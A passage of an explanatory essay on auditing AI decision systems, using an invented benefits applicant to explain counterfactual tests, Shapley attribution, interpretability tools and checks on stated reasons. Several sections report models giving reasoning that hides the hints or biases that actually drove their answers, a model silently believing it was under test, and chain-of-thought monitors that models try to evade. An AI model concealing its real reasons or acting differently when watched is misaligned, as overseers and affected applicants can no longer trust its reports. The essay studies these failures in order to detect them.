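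Other studies changed the decisive facts. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), an AI agent answered questions from documents that the researchers had edited. It responded correctly to 92% of paraphrases, where the answer should stay the same, but to only 69% of edits that changed the meaning. It could therefore look reliable in a test that used only paraphrases.

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) studied models that decide whether patients qualify for clinical trials. When a model rejected a patient, the researchers edited the record to remove the barriers the model named. The decision changed in 65% of cases for the best of the ordinary language-model systems and 27% for the worst. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits valid. Even if every faulty edit had left the decision unchanged, the rates for valid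 edits would be only about 81% and 33%. The patient records were short, so their length is unlikely to explain why many decisions stayed the same.

### Paired tests of hiring systems

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. The method also works on software, and studies of hiring systems have used it on a larger scale than most tests of free-text evidence have.

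Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles matched to real job advertisements. One profile in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose White candidates for a phone interview 2.1 percentage points more often. Every model released since 2024 either showed no clear gap or favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points. The results of auditing one model may therefore not apply to its successor.

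The average gap also understates how often the name changed the decision. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs (5.8%), favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. That rate is nearly three times the average gap. An auditor of free-text evidence should also count changes in both directions, because letters that wrongly lower some scores can cancel out letters that wrongly raise others. Pairs with two White names would have been a useful control, because they would have shown how often any change of name alters the decision.

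A system can pass a test that changes only the applicant's name because it makes little use of anything in the application. Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of AI models on eight public platforms in *Fairness Is Not Enough*. One of them, Grok-fast, gave identical average scores under every name for two of the three résumés. Webster then asked the models to rate résumés for the wrong jobs. For a human resources post, Grok-fast gave 92 out of 100 to the human resources résumé, 92 to a bank call-centre manager's, and 89 to a finance manager's. ChatGPT-fast gave them 83, 61 and 24.

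Webster also wrote two résumés for service workers with no experience relevant to a finance director post. One used financial terms nonsensically, such as by claiming to have overheard conversations about working capital. Grok-fast gave that résumé 92 and the other 15, while ChatGPT-fast gave both low scores. The test used free versions from 2025, but the result shows why a test of Ms A's letter needs a placebo that uses the right medical vocabulary but has the wrong content.

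Some systems rank people instead of scoring each one against a fixed cut-off. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested a ranking system with 100 invented candidates and versions of their résumés that differed in details such as age, sex or disability. Score changes were within the limits the researchers set, but a measure of how far candidates moved in the ranking was borderline. If an agency uses a waiting list, a letter that adds half a point could move someone past dozens of people with similar scores, so the auditor should record the person's place on the list as well as their score.

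Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using one model to write the test résumés and one from a different family to rank them, because a model may favour text in its own style. The same applies to placebo letters. If the scoring model wrote Ms A's placebo, it might score the placebo higher than a neurologist's hurried prose, making the real letter seem to matter less than it does.

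## Measuring how much weight the text received

Deleting Ms A's letter lowers her score from 48 to 46, which shows that the letter affected the score but not how much of the 48 came from it. Attribution methods estimate this by dividing a model's output among its inputs according to how much each contributed. The inputs can be whole documents, such as a form and a letter, or passages of one document.

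### Dividing the score between the form and the letter

Many of these methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The auditor adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each addition raises the score, and averages the results over every possible order. For Ms A, the auditor needs four mean scores.

| What the model receives | Mean score |
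|---|---|
| Blank form, no letter | 30 |
| Form only | 46 |
| Letter only | 36 |
| Form and letter | 48 |

If the form goes in first, it adds 16 points and the letter then adds 2. If the letter goes in first, it adds 6 and the form adds 12. On average the form contributes 14 points and the letter 4. Together they make 18, the gap between the empty file and the full one, so the letter's share is 4/18, or 22%. Writing v for the mean score, the letter's value is

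½ [v(letter) − v(nothing)] + ½ [v(form and letter) − v(form)]

The letter accounts for 22% of Ms A's score, but deleting it still leaves her at Level 3, so it made no difference to how much care she can pay for. The auditor could attribute the level instead of the score. If a single band covered scores from 30 to 39, the letter would not change the level in either order, and its share would be zero. An agency that reports a percentage therefore needs to state which output it divided, such as the score or the level.

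The letter's four points are also twice what deletion found, because the Shapley value gives half its weight to a comparison in which the form is blank. The letter adds six points in that comparison, but the agency would never score a blank form. The two points from deletion are therefore a better measure of whether the letter affected Ms A's actual score.

When documents overlap, Shapley values are more useful than deleting one document at a time. In the earlier example where her family doctor also reported the falls, either letter alone raised the score from 46 to 50, so deleting just one changed nothing. Shapley values average over both orders in which the letters can be added. The first letter added gets all four points and the second gets none, so each letter averages two.

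The number of versions to score doubles with every input, so exact values require too much computing for long files. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) sampled 50 random orders for problems with about ten passages. That takes about 500 runs instead of 1,024, but with 20 passages it would take about 1,000 instead of more than a million. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which used Shapley values to explain how language models process financial text, also named the amount of computing as a limitation. It argued that the values allow comparisons of the same input across different models, which could help an auditor find out whether an update changed how a system treats letters. One form and one letter require little computing, because there are only four versions and running each 50 times takes 200 runs.

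### The share depends on the baseline

An attribution method measures contributions against a neutral input, called the baseline. The 22% for the letter uses an empty file as the baseline. The auditor could instead use placebo text as the letter's baseline, to separate the effect of the letter's content from the effect of submitting any letter.

| What the model receives | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Blank form, placebo text | 31 |
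| Form, placebo text | 47.5 |
| Blank form, letter | 36 |
| Form and letter | 48 |

The letter now adds 5 points if it goes in first and 0.5 if it goes in second, so its value is the average, 2.75 out of 17 points, or 16%. The drop from 4 points to 2.75 is too large to be chance. If each mean comes from 50 runs with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of the difference is about 0.28, and the drop of 1.25 points is more than four times that.

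Both percentages are correct, but the 16% is easy to misread. Of the 2.75 points, 2.5 come from the comparison with a blank form. With Ms A's real form in the file, the content of her letter added only half a point, which the earlier test could not distinguish from chance. An agency could accurately report that the content received 16% of the weight while having no good evidence that it affected her score.

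A typical letter from a past applicant would be another defensible baseline. If most past applicants' letters describe worse problems than night-time falls, Ms A's letter could get a negative value. The auditor should choose the baseline before running anything and report it with the result.

### Using the model's gradients

An auditor with full access to a model can estimate contributions without removing inputs one by one. She uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. The trouble with a gradient is that it describes only one point. Ms A's four original scores fit the equation

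S = 30 + 16f + 6l − 4fl

where f and l run from 0, when the form or letter is absent, to 1, when it is complete. The last term reflects the overlap between them. With the full file, the letter's gradient is 6 − 4 = 2. With an empty file it is 6.

Integrated gradients is a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input. As f and l rise together from 0 to 1, the letter's gradient falls steadily from 6 to 2, with an average of 4, and the form's falls from 16 to 12, with an average of 14. These match the Shapley values here, though the two methods can differ when inputs interact in more complicated ways. For a model F, a real input x and a baseline x′, the contribution of input i is

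(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A computer approximates the integral using a few dozen to a few hundred points along the line. One calculation at each point covers every word, so a longer letter need not require more calculations. The method works on the lists of numbers that represent words, and because a word cannot be half present, most points on the line correspond to no possible text. The model may behave oddly at those points. The auditor also needs the model's internal settings, which a supplier that rents out its model may refuse to share.

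### Which passages counted

ContextCite works with any language model that reveals how probable its answers are. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, described the procedure:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences from the input.
2. Measure how probable the model's original answer now is.
3. Repeat with other random selections.
4. Fit an equation that predicts the probability, on a logarithmic scale, from which sentences were present.

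Each sentence's weight in the equation is its attribution score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets a weight to zero unless the data strongly support keeping it. This suits texts in which only a few sentences matter, and in one example 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Across three sets of question-answering and summarising tasks, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat several simpler methods, including removing one sentence at a time.

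One of those simpler methods used attention weights, the numbers that control how much a language model draws on each earlier word. It did almost as well as ContextCite on one model but poorly on another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) improved on it by learning how to combine the weights from different parts of the model. The resulting method, AT2, performed about as well as methods that need far more computation.

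Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguished text that causes a statement from text that supports it. If Ms A's neurologist wrote that she "no longer needs a stick" and the model inferred that she walks without difficulty, ContextCite should identify the neurologist's sentence as a cause, but a tool that looks for supporting text might find nothing. An auditor needs to know the causes, including any sentences the model misinterpreted.

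Another approach, leave-one-out, removes each passage in turn, which takes one run per passage plus one for the full text. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates the results more than 300 times faster in some settings. It reuses calculations for text that has not changed, scores paragraphs before examining sentences in the most influential ones, and substitutes a smaller model from the same family. An auditor could use the smaller model to find passages that seem influential, but would have to repeat the test for those passages on the model that decided the case.

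Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the text. The proof assumes that the model is stable, which roughly means that effects involving many passages at once are small. To estimate every leave-one-out effect to within an error ε, their method needs a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs. Each run also takes more computation than an ordinary one because it calculates several orders of derivatives. They tested the method on one question with 12 short passages, using a model of one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They acknowledged that removing the passages one by one might have been faster.

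#### When methods disagree

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares ContextCite and AttriBoT with TracLLM, which searches long texts for influential passages, and TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar text. These are some of the results for one model, Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Predicting the effect of removing passages | Finding the passage that a correct answer needs |
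|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The middle column is a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on questions about Wikipedia articles, where 1 is perfect. The right-hand column, from cybersecurity questions, combines how much of the text's benefit the model keeps when given only the top-ranked passage with how much it loses without that passage. TracLLM did best on this combined measure. ContextCite did best on the correlation, partly because the correlation favors methods that, like ContextCite, are built to predict the effects of removing text.

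An agency could exploit disagreement between methods by trying several and publishing the result that gave letters the largest share. The auditor can prevent this by naming the method in advance or reporting the results of every method she tried.

The same experiments showed that a low score can mean the model had already learned the content. The researchers trained models further on the documents that some of the passages came from, then repeated the attribution. Agreement between the old and new rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. None of the methods could reliably identify whether a fact came from the text or from training. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

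This could easily happen with medical evidence. If Ms A's letter names a disease that often causes falls, the model may raise her score because of the diagnosis, and the sentence about her falls will get almost no credit. Her score might be the same either way, but the model would have relied on what is typical of the disease rather than on what the neurologist observed. The auditor can test this by keeping the diagnosis and changing the sentence to say that she does not fall.

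### How far a model relies on text at all

Attribution can also measure how much a model relies on one type of input compared with another. *MM-SHAP* (2022) did this for models that take both text and images. It adds up the sizes of the Shapley values for the words and for regions of the image, then reports each sum as a percentage of the combined total. Calculating exact values would again require twice as many runs for each added word or region, so the method uses sampling. On a set of tests with captions, text received an average of 62.4% in one version of the ALBEF model and 56.0% in another version adapted for a different task.

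An auditor could replace the image with form answers and use the measure to compare systems. The percentage would differ from the 22% in Ms A's case, because *MM-SHAP* ignores whether a contribution is positive or negative. A letter with one sentence that adds three points and another that subtracts one would count as four points, although it raises the score by two. An auditor could therefore use the measure to find out whether a model uses letters much, but not whether they help the applicant.

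It also does not measure accuracy. The 62.4% came from a version of ALBEF that failed a task completely, classifying every correct caption as false. A system could likewise rely heavily on doctors' letters and misread them all.

### Checking that the method describes the model

Some attribution methods produce convincing results that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model. They found that some of the highlighted images depended on neither the model nor its training data.

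One check replaces the model's internal settings with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it learned remains. The highlighted areas should change substantially as this happens. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that with a method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout. This is presumably because the calculation included the picture itself.

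In the other check, researchers train a model on examples with random labels, so that it cannot learn the task, and see whether the highlights still seem meaningful. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many methods produced sensible-looking explanations of such a model's output for a picture of a handwritten zero. Only two of the methods passed both checks fully.

Similar failures can occur with text. A method might highlight "falls at night" because the words are unusual, regardless of how the model uses them. If the auditor has a copy of the model, she can randomise its settings and repeat the attribution on Ms A's letter. If the same words still get most of the credit, she should discard the method. Without a copy, she can test whether the method recovers the weights of a simple formula she already knows. These checks can only rule methods out, because a method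 that passes may still be wrong about the real model.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a correctly calculated attribution can leave the auditor unable to predict what the model would do with a slightly different letter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proved this for methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions.

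Two invented models both give Ms A's letter, which reports eight falls a month, four points more than a letter that reports none. In the first model, every fall adds half a point. In the second, the score rises by six points over the first four falls, then drops by half a point for each further fall. A ninth fall would raise her score under the first model and lower it under the second, even though the attribution is four points in both. The theorem shows that for sufficiently flexible models, any attribution is compatible with any behaviour near the actual input, so someone who has only the attribution can do no better than guess whether more falls would raise or lower her score.

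The auditor can answer that question directly by changing eight falls to nine, rerunning the case, and comparing the scores. The theorem limits what anyone can infer from an attribution alone, but the four points still measure the effect of this letter against this baseline. Attribution is therefore a good way to choose which facts to edit, and the reruns provide evidence of how the model uses them.

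In a separate result, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a ranking of correlated inputs cannot be faithful to each model, stable between models and complete. Because the form's mobility answers and the letters describe the same difficulties, two models can be equally accurate even if one relies more on the form and the other relies more on the letters. A faithful ranking must put the form first for one model and the letters first for the other, so it is not stable. It can only be stable if it leaves the two inputs unranked, which makes it incomplete.

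A retrained model might rank the inputs differently, but this matters less when the auditor is asking about a single decision. Only one version of the model scored Ms A, so an audit of her case can rank the inputs for that version alone. A claim that "the system" gives letters more weight than forms is much harder to defend, because the next update could reverse the ranking.

She can also group inputs that carry the same information and report a single value for the group. If the letter and two form answers all concern Ms A's falls, the auditor can measure their combined contribution without dividing it among them. Liu and colleagues found some support for using larger units, since the effect of removing a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. The two measures would differ for a paragraph that stated a fact twice, because removing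 either statement alone would have no effect, and the group's value would then be more reliable. Grouping does not solve the problem of the ninth fall, however, because a group's total can also hide a score that rises and then drops.

### Reading a model's internal activity

All these methods use a model's inputs and outputs, or its gradients, to infer how it used the text. Researchers have also tried to read the activations, the lists of numbers that a language model computes as it processes text. One reason, given by Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so someone who reads only their output may miss more of the process.

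*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into ordinary language. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so.

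An auditor could apply the technique just before a model gives Ms A's score. A description that mentioned falls at night would suggest that the model had picked up the fact from her letter. It would not show that the fact affected the score, because a model can represent information without using it. The description could also be wrong, since the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. The auditor would still need to edit the letter and rerun the case.

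Another technique, the J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported a version that detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, mainly by discarding noisy measurements. They described the work as preliminary but released the code, so an agency that runs an open model could try it.

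Shares can also be calculated from a model's internal activity. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) split this activity into recognisable features and traced an output back through them to each paragraph of the model's instructions. In every case, the relevant paragraph's share was higher for a specific question, such as who had created the model, than for a neutral request to write a few sentences. The neutral request was the baseline, and these shares depend on the choice of baseline, just as Ms A's did.

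Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses some of these tools. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and has moved towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been easier, and the company now runs monitors based on such tools on live systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

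If the developers do not rely mainly on these readings, a court should be cautious about accepting one as proof that a model weighed a letter. Readings that agree with the reruns would strengthen an auditor's case. If the two disagree, the reruns are better evidence because they measure the score the agency used.

### Why no percentage is the right weight

The right share for Ms A's letter depends on how many points clinicians would give her falls. At two points, 22% is correct. At five, her score would be 51, and the letter's Shapley value would be (6 + 5)/2 = 5.5 out of 21, or 26%. The share would rise by only four percentage points, but she would move from Level 3 to Level 4.

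The letter's percentage share also depends on what else is in the file. For someone whose form alone scored 36, the same letter might again add six points to a blank form and two to the completed one. The letter would still be worth four points, but out of a total of eight, so its share would be 50%. An agency that promised to give medical letters at least 25% of the weight would meet its target for this person and miss it for Ms A, even though the model treated the letter the same way in both cases. The auditor should therefore compare the model with clinicians in points rather than percentages.

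A percentage also can't establish whether a decision was lawful. The law generally lets the decision-maker choose how much weight to give evidence, so a share of zero can be lawful if the agency had a rational reason for it. A decision can be unlawful even with a large share if the model misread the letter or responded mainly to its presence. A court that heard only the 22% figure could easily conclude that the model had taken Ms A's falls into account, although placebo text produced most of the same points.

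## Checking whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The agency tells Ms A in its decision letter that it "carefully considered" her neurologist's report. The earlier reruns cast doubt on this, because she scored almost the same with an irrelevant letter. The decision letter might even include that phrase regardless of what the system did with the report.

That can easily happen when a language model drafts the letter after the scoring. Suppose the scoring model gives 48, and the cut-off rule turns this into Level 3. The agency's software then sends Ms A's file and her level to a language model and tells it to explain the decision in 300 words. That input doesn't show why the score was 48, so the language model can only produce a plausible explanation for Level 3. It can summarise the falls accurately even if they had no effect on the score. A template is worse, because its wording doesn't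 depend on the file.

Using the same model to produce a score and explain it does not guarantee that the explanation gives the real reasons. If the model gives the score first, the explanation comes too late to have influenced it. If the model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning can influence the score, but so can factors it never wrote down.

In its decision letter, the agency tells Ms A that it carefully considered her neurologist's report. An auditor can easily test whether that sentence is evidence that it did. She replaces the report with a letter about parking and has the software draft the decision letter 50 times. If the sentence still appears in the drafts, it is no evidence that anyone or anything considered the report. The same is true of a sentence that appears in 98% of letters where a report affected the score and 98% of letters where it did not. A reader who thought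 there was a 50% chance that the report affected the score should not change that estimate after reading the sentence.

### Reasons given after the event

Courts distrusted late explanations long before language models existed. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, but statutes and courts require them for some decisions. In *Doody*, a case about minimum prison terms, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working", as Sales recounted in his lecture.

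A public body that had to give reasons when it made a decision cannot ordinarily expand or change them later, particularly if no record from the time supports the new version. Sales explained that even an honest official may reshape her reasons to answer a challenge. He thought the same concern should apply to automated decisions, where agencies may be tempted to supply a justification afterwards.

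The rule has exceptions. When an agency gave no reasons at the time, courts have been willing to consider explanations in later letters. Sales thought courts should in principle be more open to this with automated systems, which often cannot give reasons immediately without slowing down. He still wanted judges to examine such reasons carefully, especially when the responsible official cannot explain the system's result herself.

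If a model drafts Ms A's letter a second after the scoring, the letter has the same date as the decision, but it is still written to fit a known result. An official who reads the draft and agrees with it has adopted reasons for supporting the result, which may not be the reasons the scoring model gave 48.

Sales also pointed out that designers can program automated systems to leave a good audit trail, which could help agencies give reasons. A saved trail can prove when the software produced an explanation, but not whether the explanation is right about the cause. If the agency reran Ms A's file a month later with and without the report and told her how the results differed, that would probably be more accurate than any explanation the model wrote on the day.

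### Changing the fact that the agency calls decisive

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the output. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. An auditor can test faithfulness by working out what a stated reason predicts, then editing the file to see whether the prediction holds.

The phrase "carefully considered" predicts very little, so the auditor first has to ask the agency what it means by it. Suppose the agency replies that Ms A's falls raised her score by two points. The auditor edits the report so that Ms A gets up at night without falling, then scores the original and edited versions 50 times each. If the agency is right, the mean score should drop from 48 to about 46.

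Suppose the score drops only to 47.6. With a standard error of 0.4, a drop of 0.4 could easily be chance, but it is four standard errors short of the two points the agency claimed. Deleting the report showed that it did add two points, but the falls were not the reason.

The agency might instead reply that it gave the report no weight because her form already recorded that she needs help at night. That could be lawful, as it was in *Plaintiff M1*. This reason would explain the unchanged score, so the auditor tests it by removing the need for help at night from the form. If the reason is genuine, the report should now raise the score. If the report still has no effect, the system would have disregarded it whatever the form contained.

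### Changing a fact that the agency calls irrelevant

Suppose the agency also tells Ms A that living alone played no part in her result. The auditor edits the file so that she lives with her husband, and the mean score drops by three points. The agency's statement is false, even if everything else in the letter is true.

Agencies rarely list what they disregarded, so auditors will more often need to test whether a fact missing from the stated reasons affected the decision. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) used this kind of test to show that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions from 13 reasoning tasks and asked for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. In some prompts, the correct option in every worked example was (A), and in others, the user suggested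 an answer. These cues led the models towards wrong answers and lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed that supported the cued answer, only one mentioned the cue.

Later language models, called reasoning models, are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, is much longer than the reasoning earlier models wrote. Some agencies may offer these traces as a record of how the system decided. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether the traces reveal what influenced the answer. They asked two reasoning models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. In cases where the hint changed the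 answer to the one it indicated, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it, so length was not a sign of honesty. Training the model further on getting answers right at first made it acknowledge hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

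Ms A's case contains an influence similar to the planted hints, although exam questions are very different from a benefits file and both models are now old. Sending any letter at all was worth about 1.5 points to her, and no sensible explanation would include that as a reason. An auditor who read only the trace would probably never suspect it.

An omission is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a false denial. A one-page letter can't mention everything that moved a score by a fraction of a point, so the auditor should decide in advance how large an effect must be before the letter has to mention it. Ms A is two points short of Level 4, so her letter should mention any factor worth three points.

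### Comparing the reasons for opposite results

About one run in six puts Ms A at Level 4, so the auditor can collect letters explaining both results for the same file. If the Level 3 letters describe her falls as occasional and the Level 4 letters describe the same falls as frequent, the software is fitting the description to the result. When scores do not vary between runs, the auditor can tell the drafting software that the result was Level 4 and compare the letter it writes with the real letter.

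A fluent letter for each level proves little, because a good lawyer could argue both sides of a borderline case. Both letters might include the same two falls a month and differ only on whether that is enough. The auditor should look for facts that differ between the letters, or for a standard that is applied only when it supports the result.

Turpin and colleagues found that kind of inconsistency in models' answers to questions about social stereotypes. Each question described two people and gave weak evidence pointing to one of them, and a second version swapped the evidence so that it pointed to the other. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer too. The models sometimes kept the stereotyped answer in both versions, and their explanations cited the evidence when it supported that answer and discounted it when it did not.

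*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found contradictions without planting any cue. The researchers asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. By the researchers' measure, this happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. The same Claude model usually failed to acknowledge hints, so an agency cannot rely on one good result to show that a model's explanations are faithful in general.

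### Measuring faithfulness across many facts

An auditor can combine these checks by comparing how much each fact affects the decision with how often the explanations cite it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Walk the Talk?*. One language model identifies the concepts in a question, such as a patient's symptoms or a person's sex, and writes versions with one concept changed. The researchers gave these versions to the model being tested to estimate each concept's effect on its answers. They then measured how closely these effects matched the concepts that the model's explanations presented as influential. The explanations hid the influence of bias in some questions about social stereotypes, and were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer in some medical questions.

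Applied to Ms A's file, the method might give these invented results:

| Fact changed | Drop in mean score | Share of draft letters that cite the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Needs help with washing | 5.0 | 40% |
| Lives alone | 3.0 | 10% |
| Walks with a stick | 1.0 | 60% |
| Falls at night | 0.5 | 90% |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.67. It would be strongly positive if the letters gave the real reasons, but these letters tend to cite the facts that mattered least. Four facts are too few for a reliable estimate, so a real audit would pool many facts from many files. Ms A could still learn from the table that living alone affected her score far more than the falls that most of the letters emphasise.

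### When reasoning traces are more reliable

A trace is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without writing out the steps. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When they made a hint so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the trace showed that the model was using it. A long income calculation might require written steps, but a model can probably add a few points for a doctor's letter without writing anything.

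Lindsey noted that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a trace may reveal less after an upgrade. The auditor should repeat these checks on the new version.

### A refusal based on a policy document that nobody could find

Sometimes it is possible to reject a stated reason without rerunning the system. In July 2026, The Law Platform, citing The Guardian, reported on a Moroccan woman who had sought asylum in the UK with her child. She said she had escaped a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence, and that her husband, a powerful convicted criminal, might kill her if she returned. The Home Office refused her claim. Its letter relied on a July 2021 Country Policy and Information Note, a type of document that guides officials on conditions in a country. According to the letter, the note showed that Morocco offered women in her position sufficient protection.

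A judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears asylum appeals, could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it had existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". He compared relying on the note to relying on "bogus evidence" and treated doing so as a serious procedural irregularity.

He was more tentative about AI. He wrote that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", which raised the possibility that a language model had invented the note. He considered this, if true, "an extremely serious failing". He did not find that the Home Office had used AI to write the letter, and the department's spokesperson did not directly address the suggestion. The woman's appeal was still before the tribunal in late July.

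The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. Someone may have confused the two documents, but the internal note does not support the reasoning either. It described widespread child marriage and the lack of an explicit ban on marital rape, and it did not find that women at risk of forced marriage or domestic violence would generally be safe in Morocco.

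The Home Office uses language models in asylum work. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), one tool based on GPT-4o summarises interviews, and another answers officials' questions about country policy. All asylum decision-makers have had access to the policy tool since July 2025. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, drew on ministers' answers and freedom-of-information responses. It found that the department had no quality check on the text the policy tool generates and did not tell applicants when officials used AI to summarise their case and country information. It is not publicly known whether either tool played a part in the Moroccan woman's refusal.

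Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reported a Canadian case in which a Federal Court judge said that a false citation undermined the decision. Such a citation does not show whether a person or an automated system produced it, because people also misremember sources and copy references they have not read. For the applicant, the missing document matters more than who or what cited it, because she cannot answer evidence that does not exist.

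### Why agencies should still give reasons

The Moroccan woman's refusal letter also shows why specific reasons are useful. The judge could look for the note because the letter gave its type and date. If the Home Office had written only that it had "carefully considered all available country information", he would not have known which document to look for.

Ms A's agency could write, "We added two points because your neurologist wrote in the second paragraph of the letter that you fall at night about twice a month." Ms A can check the paragraph and the frequency herself, without access to the system. If the neurologist wrote "twice a week", she has a clear error to raise on appeal. The auditor can then alter the frequency in the letter and see whether the score changes.

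Specific reasons also let an auditor compare cases. If the agency gives Ms A two points for falls at night but gives none to someone with the same form answers and similar falls, and states this in its reasons, it has to explain the difference. Stock sentences never contradict each other, so an agency that wants to avoid scrutiny has an incentive to use them. An auditor should therefore give no credit for a statement that would be true of any file.

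Even an accurate citation doesn't prove that the cited passage affected the result, because software can search for a supporting passage after producing the result. A reviewer could confirm that the neurologist's second paragraph mentions the falls, but would have to rerun the system with the falls removed from the letter to find out whether they added the two points.

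## Checking what a human decision-maker read

An official's signature on a decision shows who is responsible for it but not what she read. The official in Ms A's case may have seen only the score and a summary, had no time to open the neurologist's letter, or read the letter and trusted the score anyway. An auditor therefore needs evidence of what the official saw, how long she spent reading it, and whether it could have changed her mind.

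### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much and stop looking for other information. Researchers first noticed it in aircraft crews. It can lead people to miss a problem because the software did not point it out, which psychologists call an omission error. An official makes this error if they never learn of Ms A's falls because the summary leaves them out. Automation bias can also lead people to follow wrong advice, which is a commission error. For example, an official might read about the falls and still accept a score that ignores them.

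Kazim and Tomlinson's *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (2023) describes a 2012 review in which Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt examined 74 papers and found automation bias in many fields. The reviewers pooled studies of medical software and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26%. For example, if doctors working alone made mistakes in 20% of cases, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%.

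Experiments on public administration have had different results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands, with 2,854 participants. Participants imagined they were on a school board deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a number predicting the teacher's future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a person had. Participants who were told it came from an algorithm were not more likely to follow it in any of the experiments, and they were less likely to follow it in the third, whose participants were civil servants. The researchers attributed this to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to select benefit claimants for scrutiny, partly by nationality.

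Like Ms A's case, these experiments set a number beside a piece of writing. But they compared an algorithm's number with a person's number, so they do not show that participants gave the written evaluation enough weight. Participants in both groups could have relied too heavily on the number. In the second experiment, participants were also more likely to rely on a low prediction when the teacher had a Moroccan name.

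Working conditions affect how much people defer to software. Kazim and Tomlinson described research in which automation bias appeared even when people had only one task, particularly if the software's output was hard to check. Having too little to do can also make people careless. In another study, participants trusted an automated aid until they saw it make mistakes. Explaining why it might make mistakes restored their trust, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Training that explains a tool's weaknesses could therefore make officials rely on it more.

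### The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews

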